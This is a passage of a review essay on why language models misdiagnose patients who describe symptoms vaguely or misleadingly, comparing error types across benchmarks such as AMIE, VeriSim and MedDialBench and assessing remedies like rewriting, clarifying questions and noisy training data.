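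AMIE first asked for the main complaint, then chose its questions based on the diagnoses under consideration and the information still missing. It summarized the history and invited the patient to correct it before presenting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's medical record and settled on a final diagnosis.

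AMIE ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 75%, and somewhere in a list of up to seven in 90%. Suggestions that were very close but not exact also counted. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% is about 46% to 66%.

We cannot tell how much accuracy AMIE lost to noisy descriptions. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not also give AMIE a clean version of each history. AMIE's first choice was wrong in 44% of cases, which include patients who described their symptoms badly as well as patients whose illness nobody could have identified without an examination or a blood test.

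The researchers did compare AMIE with the patients' own doctors. Physicians who didn't know which was which rated the two lists of possible diagnoses, and the quality ratings did not differ significantly. They rated the doctors' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. This comparison can't replace a control group, because the doctors had examined the patients, could read their records, and had been sent the AMIE conversation, including its list of diagnoses. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the conversation.

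Sending the list to the doctors may also have raised AMIE's score. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgment. If AMIE's list influenced that judgment, the final diagnosis was more likely to match the list. AMIE's accuracy was higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but not significantly, and illnesses that doctors diagnose without tests may be easier to identify.

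The patients probably described their symptoms more clearly than most people who consult a chatbot. All had English as their primary language and used a laptop or desktop computer, and 55% said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own. They also knew that a physician was watching the conversation. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. The man with the heart attack would have been left out both because his case was an emergency and because he was typing on a phone.

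Even so, some familiar kinds of noise appeared. Two people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. One wanted to talk about a pregnancy and the other about a mental health problem. AMIE once treated a patient's past operation as a future one, and the supervising physician corrected the error afterwards. Supervisors said that AMIE was good at steering unfocused accounts back to the important details. They also said that older patients often needed much longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medical history to report.

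The researchers also used Gemini to track AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. After the patient's first message, the list was already much more accurate in conversations that ended with the right diagnosis than in those that ended with a wrong one, and it improved with further questions. In the conversations that ended with a wrong diagnosis, the list did not improve, but AMIE's confidence still rose. Either a poor opening description or a disease that is hard to recognize from a conversation could produce that pattern.

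## How errors on patient language differ from errors on clinical text

Some of AMIE's wrong diagnoses may not have been caused by how the patients wrote, because models also misdiagnose cases that professionals have described completely and clearly. We need to know what kinds of errors models make on those cases before we can tell which errors noisy descriptions add.

### Errors on clean text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, gave seven models 67 difficult cases from Chinese medical casebooks, all involving digestive symptoms. They gave each model each case four times and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. In 928 of the 1,876 responses, none of the listed diagnoses was correct or, in their term, "instructive". They sorted these failures by cause, and five gastroenterologists did the same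 for their own errors.

| Reader | Wrong responses | Lacked knowledge | Ignored a key clue | Misinterpreted a key clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90 | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| Five physicians | 224 | 64.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

These were the three best models. Lack of knowledge accounted for a larger share of errors in weaker models, at 32% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 19% for GPT-3.5. The contrast with the physicians may be exaggerated, because physicians know when a disease is unfamiliar to them, while the researchers had to infer what a model knew from its replies.

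*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) includes an example of a misinterpreted clue. The patient had tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The model recognized the evidence it needed (the fever, the raised cell count in the spinal fluid, the abnormal brain scan and the antibodies) but diagnosed a different inflammatory disease of the brain.

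Extracting facts seems to be less of a problem when a professional wrote the text. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios* tested seven models on 47 hospital admission records, and its error analysis attributed none of the completely wrong diagnoses to a failure to extract information or to an invented fact. But there were few such diagnoses, at most three per model.

The mix of errors also depends on the disease. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, tested four models on a common lung disease and on relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models made only 12 errors on the lung disease, and in ten of them they missed a specific feature of the illness. They made 55 wrong diagnoses on the rare disease, in which the researchers identified 61 faults. The most common fault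 was neglecting negative evidence, such as a normal test result (34%), followed by missing a specific feature (23%). In another 15%, the model favoured a common disease despite recognizing clues to the rare one.

Wang and colleagues reworded their cases to sound more like patients but kept the clinical detail, so their text is still partly clinical. Real patients rarely list the symptoms they don't have. When a patient's message leaves out this negative evidence, a model can err by failing to ask for it rather than by neglecting it.

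A model that has to ask for facts can also stop asking too early, even when every answer is clear. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this with VivaBench, in which a program supplies facts from a published case only when the model requests them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the right disease first in 69% of cases when it saw all the facts and in 35% when it had to ask. A language model attributed 47% of 738 failures to poor initial hypotheses, 39% to settling on a diagnosis too early, 12% to inadequate tests and 1% to errors in disease codes.

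*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 32 models tested on 20 complex blood cancer cases. The most common flaws in the models' written reasoning were ending the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before checking it, and sticking to a first impression. The models obtained 57% of the available information in the first round of each case but only 26% in the last.

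Some large language models often commit to an answer prematurely, even without a confusing patient. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, and five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Exam questions push a model to choose, but the same models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions.

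### VeriSim's failures with noisy patients

Mansouri and colleagues sorted their doctor models' failures into three kinds. In 43.6% of failures, a tangent misdirected the model. For example, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a family trip, and the model pursues travel-related infections. In 38.2%, the model did not clarify an everyday term, such as "sugar problems" for type 2 diabetes. In the other 18.2%, it committed to a diagnosis too early, particularly when patients withheld key symptoms.

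The errors on everyday terms differ most from those on clean text. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, a test on real cases of nerve disease, none of GPT-4o's 69 errors came from misinterpreting the query. But VeriSim did not test GPT-4o, so the difference may come partly from the models.

Premature commitment makes up a smaller share of the failures in VeriSim than in VivaBench, but noise did not necessarily make it less frequent. Adding a new kind of error lowers the share of existing ones even if they are just as frequent as before. For example, if a model commits too early in 10 of its 20 errors on clean text, and noise adds 20 misunderstandings, the share of premature commitment falls from 50% to 25%.

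VeriSim's breakdown is also weak evidence. VeriSim doesn't report how many failures were examined, who classified them, or what the breakdown was for clean patients. The percentages match 24, 21 and 10 out of 55, and no smaller total gives all three, while the published accuracies imply about 970 wrong diagnoses with noisy patients. If the sample was 55, tangents lead everyday terms by only three cases. The breakdown also has no category for cases where the model understood the patient but still chose the wrong disease, which is the typical error on clean text.

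#### An HIV infection diagnosed as mononucleosis

One published conversation shows how hard it is to attribute an error to a single cause. The simulated patient is a 21-year-old man with early HIV infection. His listed symptoms are swollen lymph nodes, fever, night sweats, weight loss, sores in the mouth and on the genitals, nausea and diarrhoea. The simulator makes him panic and avoid embarrassing subjects.

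The patient begs for help with a terrible headache and fevers. In reply to the doctor model's first question, he says that the headache came on slowly and hurts at the top and sides of his head, and he worries that something is wrong with his brain. Asked how long he has had the fever, he says a few weeks, mentions night sweats and weight loss over perhaps three months, and asks whether he is dying. Asked about swollen glands, he says he has lumps in his neck and under his arms and fears that they are cancer. When asked about nausea and diarrhoea, he reports nausea and "bathroom issues".

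The model's last question is about sores or rashes. The patient hesitates, describes painful sores in his mouth, starts to mention something else, then says it is embarrassing and asks to focus on "the other stuff". The model doesn't follow up on what he left out. It suggests a systemic infection, "possibly infectious mononucleosis" (glandular fever), and recommends comprehensive blood tests.

Mansouri and colleagues classify this as misdirection by noise, although they also blame the concealed genital sores. The conversation fits concealment better. The patient's panic diverted at most one of the model's questions, the one about the headache, and by the end he had disclosed every listed symptom except the genital sores. (The headache isn't on the list, so either the list is incomplete or the simulated patient invented it.) The model stopped asking questions just after he revealed that he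 was hiding something, and it never asked about his sexual history or a previous HIV test.

Early HIV infection can closely resemble mononucleosis, so a careful doctor would have considered both even without hearing about the genital sores. The error looks more like settling on a diagnosis too early than being misled. How serious it was depends on whether the "comprehensive" blood tests included one for HIV.

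The other two published failures also fit their labels poorly. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the misdiagnosed panic attack to premature commitment, although the model had ordered heart tests before deciding. They attribute the third failure, in which the model diagnoses a woman's chronic sinusitis as acute, to semantic ambiguity, their term for unclear everyday language. The woman says that her symptoms have lasted "weeks, maybe months". Her timeline is vague, but she uses no everyday word whose meaning is unclear.

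### Missing facts and false facts

*MedDialBench* gives a better idea of where a diagnosis goes wrong, because it measures both accuracy and information coverage, the share of relevant facts that the doctor models obtain. With cooperative patients, average coverage was 0.76. The table shows the average changes with three kinds of difficult patient.

| Patient's behaviour | Change in coverage | Change in accuracy (points) |
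|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms | −0.06 | −22.4 |
| Withholds facts | about −0.08 | −9.9 |
| Dominates the conversation | about −0.08 | −8.2 |

Each patient had 8 to 16 relevant facts, so all these losses in coverage amount to roughly one fact per case. The number of missing facts can't explain why accuracy fell more than twice as much with patients who invented symptoms as with those who withheld facts, because the models learned slightly more of the truth from the patients who invented symptoms.

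When a patient withholds facts, the failure can occur while the model is gathering information, even if its reasoning is sound. In one case, a patient with haemophilia hides his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The models diagnose bleeding after a tooth extraction, which *MedDialBench* describes as "the correct interpretation of an incomplete picture". When a patient invents symptoms, the model usually has most of the true facts as well, so the failure seems to occur later, when it weighs them against the false ones.

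*MedDialBench* calls this "reasoning corruption", but its data don't establish that the model's reasoning is at fault. If a feverish patient falsely reports a headache and a sore neck, even a perfect doctor might suspect meningitis. The model's reasoning is at fault only if the true information was enough to show that the rest was false.

Coverage also counts every fact equally, so a small drop in coverage can hide the omission of a decisive fact. In the case of the dangerous reaction to haloperidol, the patient's false symptoms pointed to meningitis, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines. Invented symptoms can therefore also impair information gathering by steering questions away from the most important fact.

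Some kinds of false information do more harm than others. When patients denied real findings, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, about as much as when they withheld facts. *MedDialBench* offers a plausible explanation: denial mostly removes evidence for the right disease, whereas inventing findings also adds evidence for a wrong one.

Missing information causes errors on clinical text as well as on patient language, though patients may leave out more. When Yang and colleagues cut their case records down to admission notes and basic laboratory tests, the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's diagnostic lists that contained a correct or instructive diagnosis fell from 76.1% to 45.1%.

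### Identifying the errors that noise causes

When a model misdiagnoses a noisy patient, it might have made the same error with a clean one. In VeriSim, the seven doctor models together made 59% as many errors with clean patients as with noisy ones, so more than half of the noisy failures could have happened anyway. Nobody can identify these failures from the noisy conversations alone, because a tangent followed by a wrong diagnosis looks the same whether or not the tangent affected the diagnosis.

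The solution is to test the same cases in both versions and sort them into four groups. Here is an invented result for 100 cases:

| | Noisy version right | Noisy version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Clean version wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model makes 30 errors on the noisy versions, but it also failed on 16 of those cases without noise. Noise could have caused only the other 14 errors, shown in the top right. A reviewer who blames noise for 25 of the 30 has therefore included at least 11 cases that the model also got wrong on clean text. The model got the four cases in the bottom left wrong on clean text but right on noisy text, which is why accuracy falls by 10 points instead of 14.

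Even 14 losses probably overstates the effect of noise, because a model's answers can vary when the text stays the same. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 47.8% over four rounds with the same 67 cases. If a second run of the clean versions turned five of the 80 right answers wrong, noise would explain only about nine of the 14 losses.

A model may also make different errors on the clean and noisy versions of the 16 cases in the bottom right. For example, it might overlook a clue in the clean version and attribute the symptoms to the curry in the noisy one, in which case the noise has changed the cause of the error but not the score.

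*MedDialBench* comes closest to this kind of analysis. It selected cases that a model had diagnosed correctly when the patient was cooperative and when the patient showed each of two difficult behaviours alone, then counted how many the model got wrong when the patient showed both. The failure rate was 35% to 44% for pairs of behaviours that included invention and 11% to 16% for other pairs. Ordinary variation may explain part of the lower rate, but probably not the gap.

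None of these studies used a single set of categories to classify errors on clean and noisy versions of the same cases. Comparing VeriSim with the clean-text studies therefore mixes the effect of noise with differences in models, cases and definitions. VeriSim has conversations with both clean and noisy patients, so classifying its clean failures in the same way as its noisy ones would be an easy first step.

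### Direction, confidence and the chance of noticing

Noise may also change which wrong diagnosis a model gives. The few published cases suggest that when facts are missing, the model tends to choose a more ordinary explanation, such as bleeding after an extraction instead of haemophilia. Some of the errors that Wang and colleagues found also favoured common diseases, as one would expect when the evidence is weaker. The published cases also suggest that false or irrelevant facts lead the model towards a disease that fits them, which may be milder or more serious than the real one.

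These cases don't show how often each pattern occurs, and none of these studies measured whether noise made the wrong diagnoses more or less serious. The experiments on tone don't establish this either, because they measured advice rather than diagnoses, and the direction of the change differed between models.

Ideally, a model's confidence would stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when important facts are missing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes being too sure of a wrong diagnosis from failing to recognize when to ask a question or decline to answer. The two need not occur together, because a model may have little confidence and answer anyway. The paper proposes testing for both with pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without.

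Misplaced confidence is common even with clean facts. In VivaBench, all six models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept after ordering tests, whether or not those diagnoses were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average stated confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.77, while the share of cases in which its first choice was exactly right rose from 17% to 35%. Some of its other choices were close to the right diagnosis, so the gap between these figures overstates its overconfidence. AMIE's rising confidence in conversations that ended with a wrong diagnosis may therefore have had little to do with noise. Comparing stated confidence on clean and noisy versions of the same cases would help to show whether noise contributed, but none of these studies published such a comparison.

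A persuasive explanation is also a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the written reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of the grades reached the threshold for high quality, but the 32 models in the study averaged only 56% accuracy. Length might be a better warning sign, since *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, but a patient who sees only one reply can't tell whether it is longer than usual.

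Patients are probably more likely to notice an error the model introduced than one that began with their own account. If the model misunderstands "sugar" and writes that the patient eats too many sweets, the patient can correct it. If the patient supplied the false fact or mistaken theory, a wrong diagnosis may sound like confirmation. The simulated patient with chronic sinusitis said at the start that she had a sinus infection and needed antibiotics. When the model diagnosed acute sinusitis and prescribed them, she replied, "See, I knew it was sinusitis." Because she was simulated, her reply only illustrates the problem. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, real people were poor at picking out the models' correct suggestions, but they were working from an accurate written scenario, so the trial can't show how often people notice an error that began with their own mistaken account.

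## Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

Researchers have proposed rewriting a patient's message as a clinical summary, asking the patient questions, and training models on noisy accounts. Whether each remedy works is also evidence about what caused the errors. A program that rewrites a message has only that message to work from, so it has no new facts about the patient to add. If the rewrite restores accuracy, the message already contained the facts needed and the diagnosing model had failed to use them. If accuracy returns only after the patient answers a question, facts were probably missing. This inference is weaker, because the patient may have only restated part of the message more clearly.

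### Rewriting the message before diagnosis

Some evidence suggests that rewriting could help. Hong and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by blocking models from using an irrelevant sentence, and a summary that left the sentence out might do the same. Mama and colleagues cite a 2025 system that improved accuracy by having a model simulate a consultation and generate follow-up questions for itself. Because no patient answered the questions, any real gain must have come from better use of the original text.

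However, no published test seems to compare top-1 accuracy on patients' own messages before and after such a rewrite. The closest is in *Green Shielding*, where neutral rewrites of real messages made the models' lists of diagnoses more plausible but less complete.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on hospital data. The researchers assembled what was known about 1,053 emergency patients on arrival: sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medical history. A language model then rewrote these facts as a narrative. Five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose from 50 diagnosis groups, and the rewriting raised their accuracy by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.5).

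The same rewriting model, with the same instructions, also summarized records completed after the diagnosis. Accuracy on those summaries was a further 13.2 points higher, so the extra content mattered far more than the narrative form. Some of that content was hindsight, and some was history that the patient could have given on arrival but that was missing from the triage record. Anyone who compares raw messages with summaries of full hospital records could easily credit rewriting with a gain that came from extra facts.

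Even the 1.5 points may not be due to form alone, because the rewritten versions included a diagnosis more often than the originals did. But triage records contain little rambling to remove, so rewriting could help more with a message like the frightened man's.

### How a summary can hide uncertainty

Suppose a patient writes, "my chest feels bad, maybe since last week", and a model summarizes this as "seven-day history of chest pain". The summary is more precise than the message justifies.

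| Patient's words | Summary | Unsupported change |
|---|---|---|
| "feels bad" | "pain" | Excludes tightness, breathlessness and a racing heart |
| "last week" | "seven-day" | On a Wednesday, "last week" means roughly three to nine days ago |
| "maybe" | Nothing | Removes the doubt about when it began |

A faithful summary would be "chest 'feels bad', nature unclear; onset uncertain, possibly last week". It is no more informative than the message, but it makes both gaps obvious.

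A model can fill gaps in a patient's description by asking what the feeling is like and whether it is constant or comes and goes. Suppose the patient replies that a tightness came on twice last week on the stairs and faded with rest, but this morning it began while she was sitting and hasn't stopped. That pattern suggests a heart attack or the threat of one, and she needs an ambulance. A steady week of pain fits a strained muscle much better, so a model that reads only the summary might suggest a routine appointment. No rewrite could have recovered the pattern, because her original message didn't contain it. The wording of the question also matters, because "So it's been about a week?" could lead her to say yes, which would seem to confirm the summary's false precision.

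Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models make this kind of error with clinicians' notes. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarize notes for another clinician. The models kept only 50–55% of the marked findings. In 38–42% of those they kept, they dropped the qualifying phrase, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". An instruction to preserve uncertainty reduced this to 24–29%. The models dropped the phrase more often when they rewrote the notes for patients, at 43–45% without the instruction and 34–40% with it.

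These percentages cover more than lost doubt, because about a third of the phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of". When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly to classify the level of certainty, it was correct in 78% of cases, so an inability to recognize doubt doesn't fully explain why it failed to preserve it. Nobody seems to have made the same count for patients' messages.

A patient could catch such errors by checking the summary. In the Boston clinic study, AMIE invited every patient to correct its summary, so the effect of the invitation is unknown.

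### Asking the patient

In an example from *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), the researchers replaced a doctor's references to drugs, surgery, scans and examination findings with everyday language, and the resulting draft note lacked specifics. Answers to five clarifying questions, starting with the names of the medicines, raised the note's completeness score from 47 to 69. This is a single example, from the condition where the method helped most, and it measured the quality of a note rather than the accuracy of a diagnosis.

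*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis on a much larger scale, using 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* turned into simulated consultations. The model playing the doctor starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then has up to 50 turns to ask questions and request examinations or tests. The simulated patient answers briefly in everyday language and volunteers nothing.

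The researchers also gave each model the complete case, and then the consultation by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that had done best on its own. Accuracy here includes partly correct diagnoses.

| Model | Complete case | Its own consultation | GLM's consultation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% |
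| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% |

The three weakest models recovered about two-thirds or more of their lost accuracy when another model, GLM, gathered the facts for them. This is good evidence that missing information caused much of the loss. But better questions to the patient explain only part of the improvement, because GLM also requested more tests than any other model, and its consultations included its own written interpretations of the scans and other images. The complete-case scores don't show what questions alone could achieve either, because the complete cases include test results that someone typing at home wouldn't have.

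### Choosing a useful question

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark, MediQ, as showing that simply telling a model to ask questions can make its diagnoses worse. The model also has to choose useful questions. *MedClarify* (2026) chooses them by estimating how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and reports a substantial improvement in accuracy.

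The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If angina (chest discomfort from poor blood flow to the heart) and acid reflux are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose 80% of people with angina, but only 20% of those with reflux, would say that the discomfort comes on with effort. After either answer, one disease has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.28 bits. Asking whether the chest "feels bad" doesn't reduce it at all if people with either disease are equally likely to say yes.

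A model's choice of which fact to ask for may be little better than chance. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the facts in 50 synthetic cases. A model could give a diagnosis, refer the patient to a clinician, or ask for one more fact. The researchers compared the fact Qwen 3.8 27B chose from a list with one picked at random, in 105 instances where it asked and a fact was available.

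Qwen diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time when it chose the extra fact itself and 38.1% when the fact was random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also gave a diagnosis more often when it chose the fact (67.6% against 57.1%), although that result was borderline. About two-thirds of the diagnoses it gave were right in both conditions, so the chosen fact may have increased how often Qwen answered more than how accurate its answers were.

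Models also tend to stop asking questions too early. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems with a known number of missing facts. In logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. On tasks based on medical decision trees, asking questions in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model obtained every fact it needed.

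A better initial guess at the diagnosis may help recover accuracy. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) added a model, trained on clinical experience, that first screened for high-risk diseases. The main models then diagnosed about as well in consultations as they did from complete records. This result fits the idea that a model asks better questions when it is already considering the right disease.

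### MTDiag

Chouayfati and colleagues designed *MTDiag*, released in August 2026, to measure both how well a model takes a history and whether it reaches the right diagnosis. They have not yet tested any doctor models with it.

The dataset combines 1.3 million synthetic cases from DDXPlus, records of 68,346 emergency department patients, and 415 cases from published reports. The researchers removed patients from the hospital records if they came by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10, or were in the most urgent triage category, because they thought these patients would be unlikely to consult a chatbot. These criteria would exclude many people like the man with the heart attack.

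Each case becomes a structured record that hides the diagnosis from the doctor model and separates symptoms the patient denies from those nobody has mentioned. Before the consultation, a language model trained to write like a chatbot user turns the symptoms into sentences, some precise and some colloquial. During the consultation, a second model can only select from these sentences, so it cannot invent symptoms. The system can also add noise and vary health literacy, but the researchers leave generating and checking such variants at scale to future work.

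In one example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. One doctor model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and identifies the disease. The other asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The two conversations only illustrate the scoring. One proposed score gives credit for asking about symptoms of the true disease, with more weight for common symptoms. It gives no credit for questions that help rule out other diseases, though good doctors ask those too.

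### The costs and limits of questions

Each question takes time, and further questions soon help less. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), researchers cut consultations short at different points and asked an early version of AMIE for a diagnosis. Its accuracy began to level off within 10 turns. In the tests by Ravenda and colleagues, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but one was right in 47% of cases and the other in 26%.

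The simulated patients in these tests never leave a consultation early. If 2% of real users left after each question, as a hypothetical figure, 82% would remain after ten questions and 36% after fifty. A model that was right 50% of the time after ten questions would correctly diagnose 41% of the people who started, while one that needed fifty questions to reach 60% would correctly diagnose only 22%. A long consultation could limit the harm from people leaving by giving any urgent warning early.

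Questions also help less when the patient is mistaken. In the angina example, suppose one answer in four is wrong because people misremember when the discomfort started. After the answer, the more likely disease has a probability of only 65%, and the information gained falls from 0.28 bits to 0.07. A model that assumes every answer is true will still put the probability at 80%. *MedDialBench* concluded that questions can recover withheld facts but don't correct false ones. Pressing a patient for an exact date may even turn an honest "maybe" into a confident guess.

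### Training on noisy accounts

Training can help a model use facts that are present but badly expressed. Mishra and colleagues found a hint of this when training a probe on several registers made it better at detecting correct answers, although the underlying models had not changed.

The clearest test of noisy training data used ambulance reports. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein describe 8,556 synthetic reports to emergency departments, in styles from professional to distracted, with added speech-recognition errors. A small model learned to predict which area of the department and which of 18 specialties each patient needed. Without the noisy reports in its training data, its macro-F1 score fell by 6.6 points for the area and 10.6 for the specialty. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed and false assignments and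 gives every category equal weight.

Removing the noisy reports may also have left the model with less training data, and the paper doesn't describe a comparison with an equal number of clean reports. The model's task was to route paramedics' reports rather than diagnose from patients' accounts.

The published scores for the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark come from classifiers trained on clean accounts, so they don't show that training on deliberate noise makes models more robust, although Apartsin and Aperstein list the benchmark as another case of this. Training the same classifiers on some of the benchmark's 2,400 noisy accounts would be a simple test. The results would need careful interpretation, because some of those accounts contain false clues. A classifier that learned to answer "psoriasis" when a patient mentions hives and a new cat could score better on the benchmark but do worse with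 real allergy patients.

Other training methods change how the model receives the facts. *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (2025) converts exam questions and case reports into conversations in which patients describe their illness in plain language, and trains a model to write the doctor's next reply. This gives the model practice with everyday wording and facts that emerge gradually. Because the conversion preserves the technical details, the model gets no practice with patients who forget dates or have mistaken theories about their illness.
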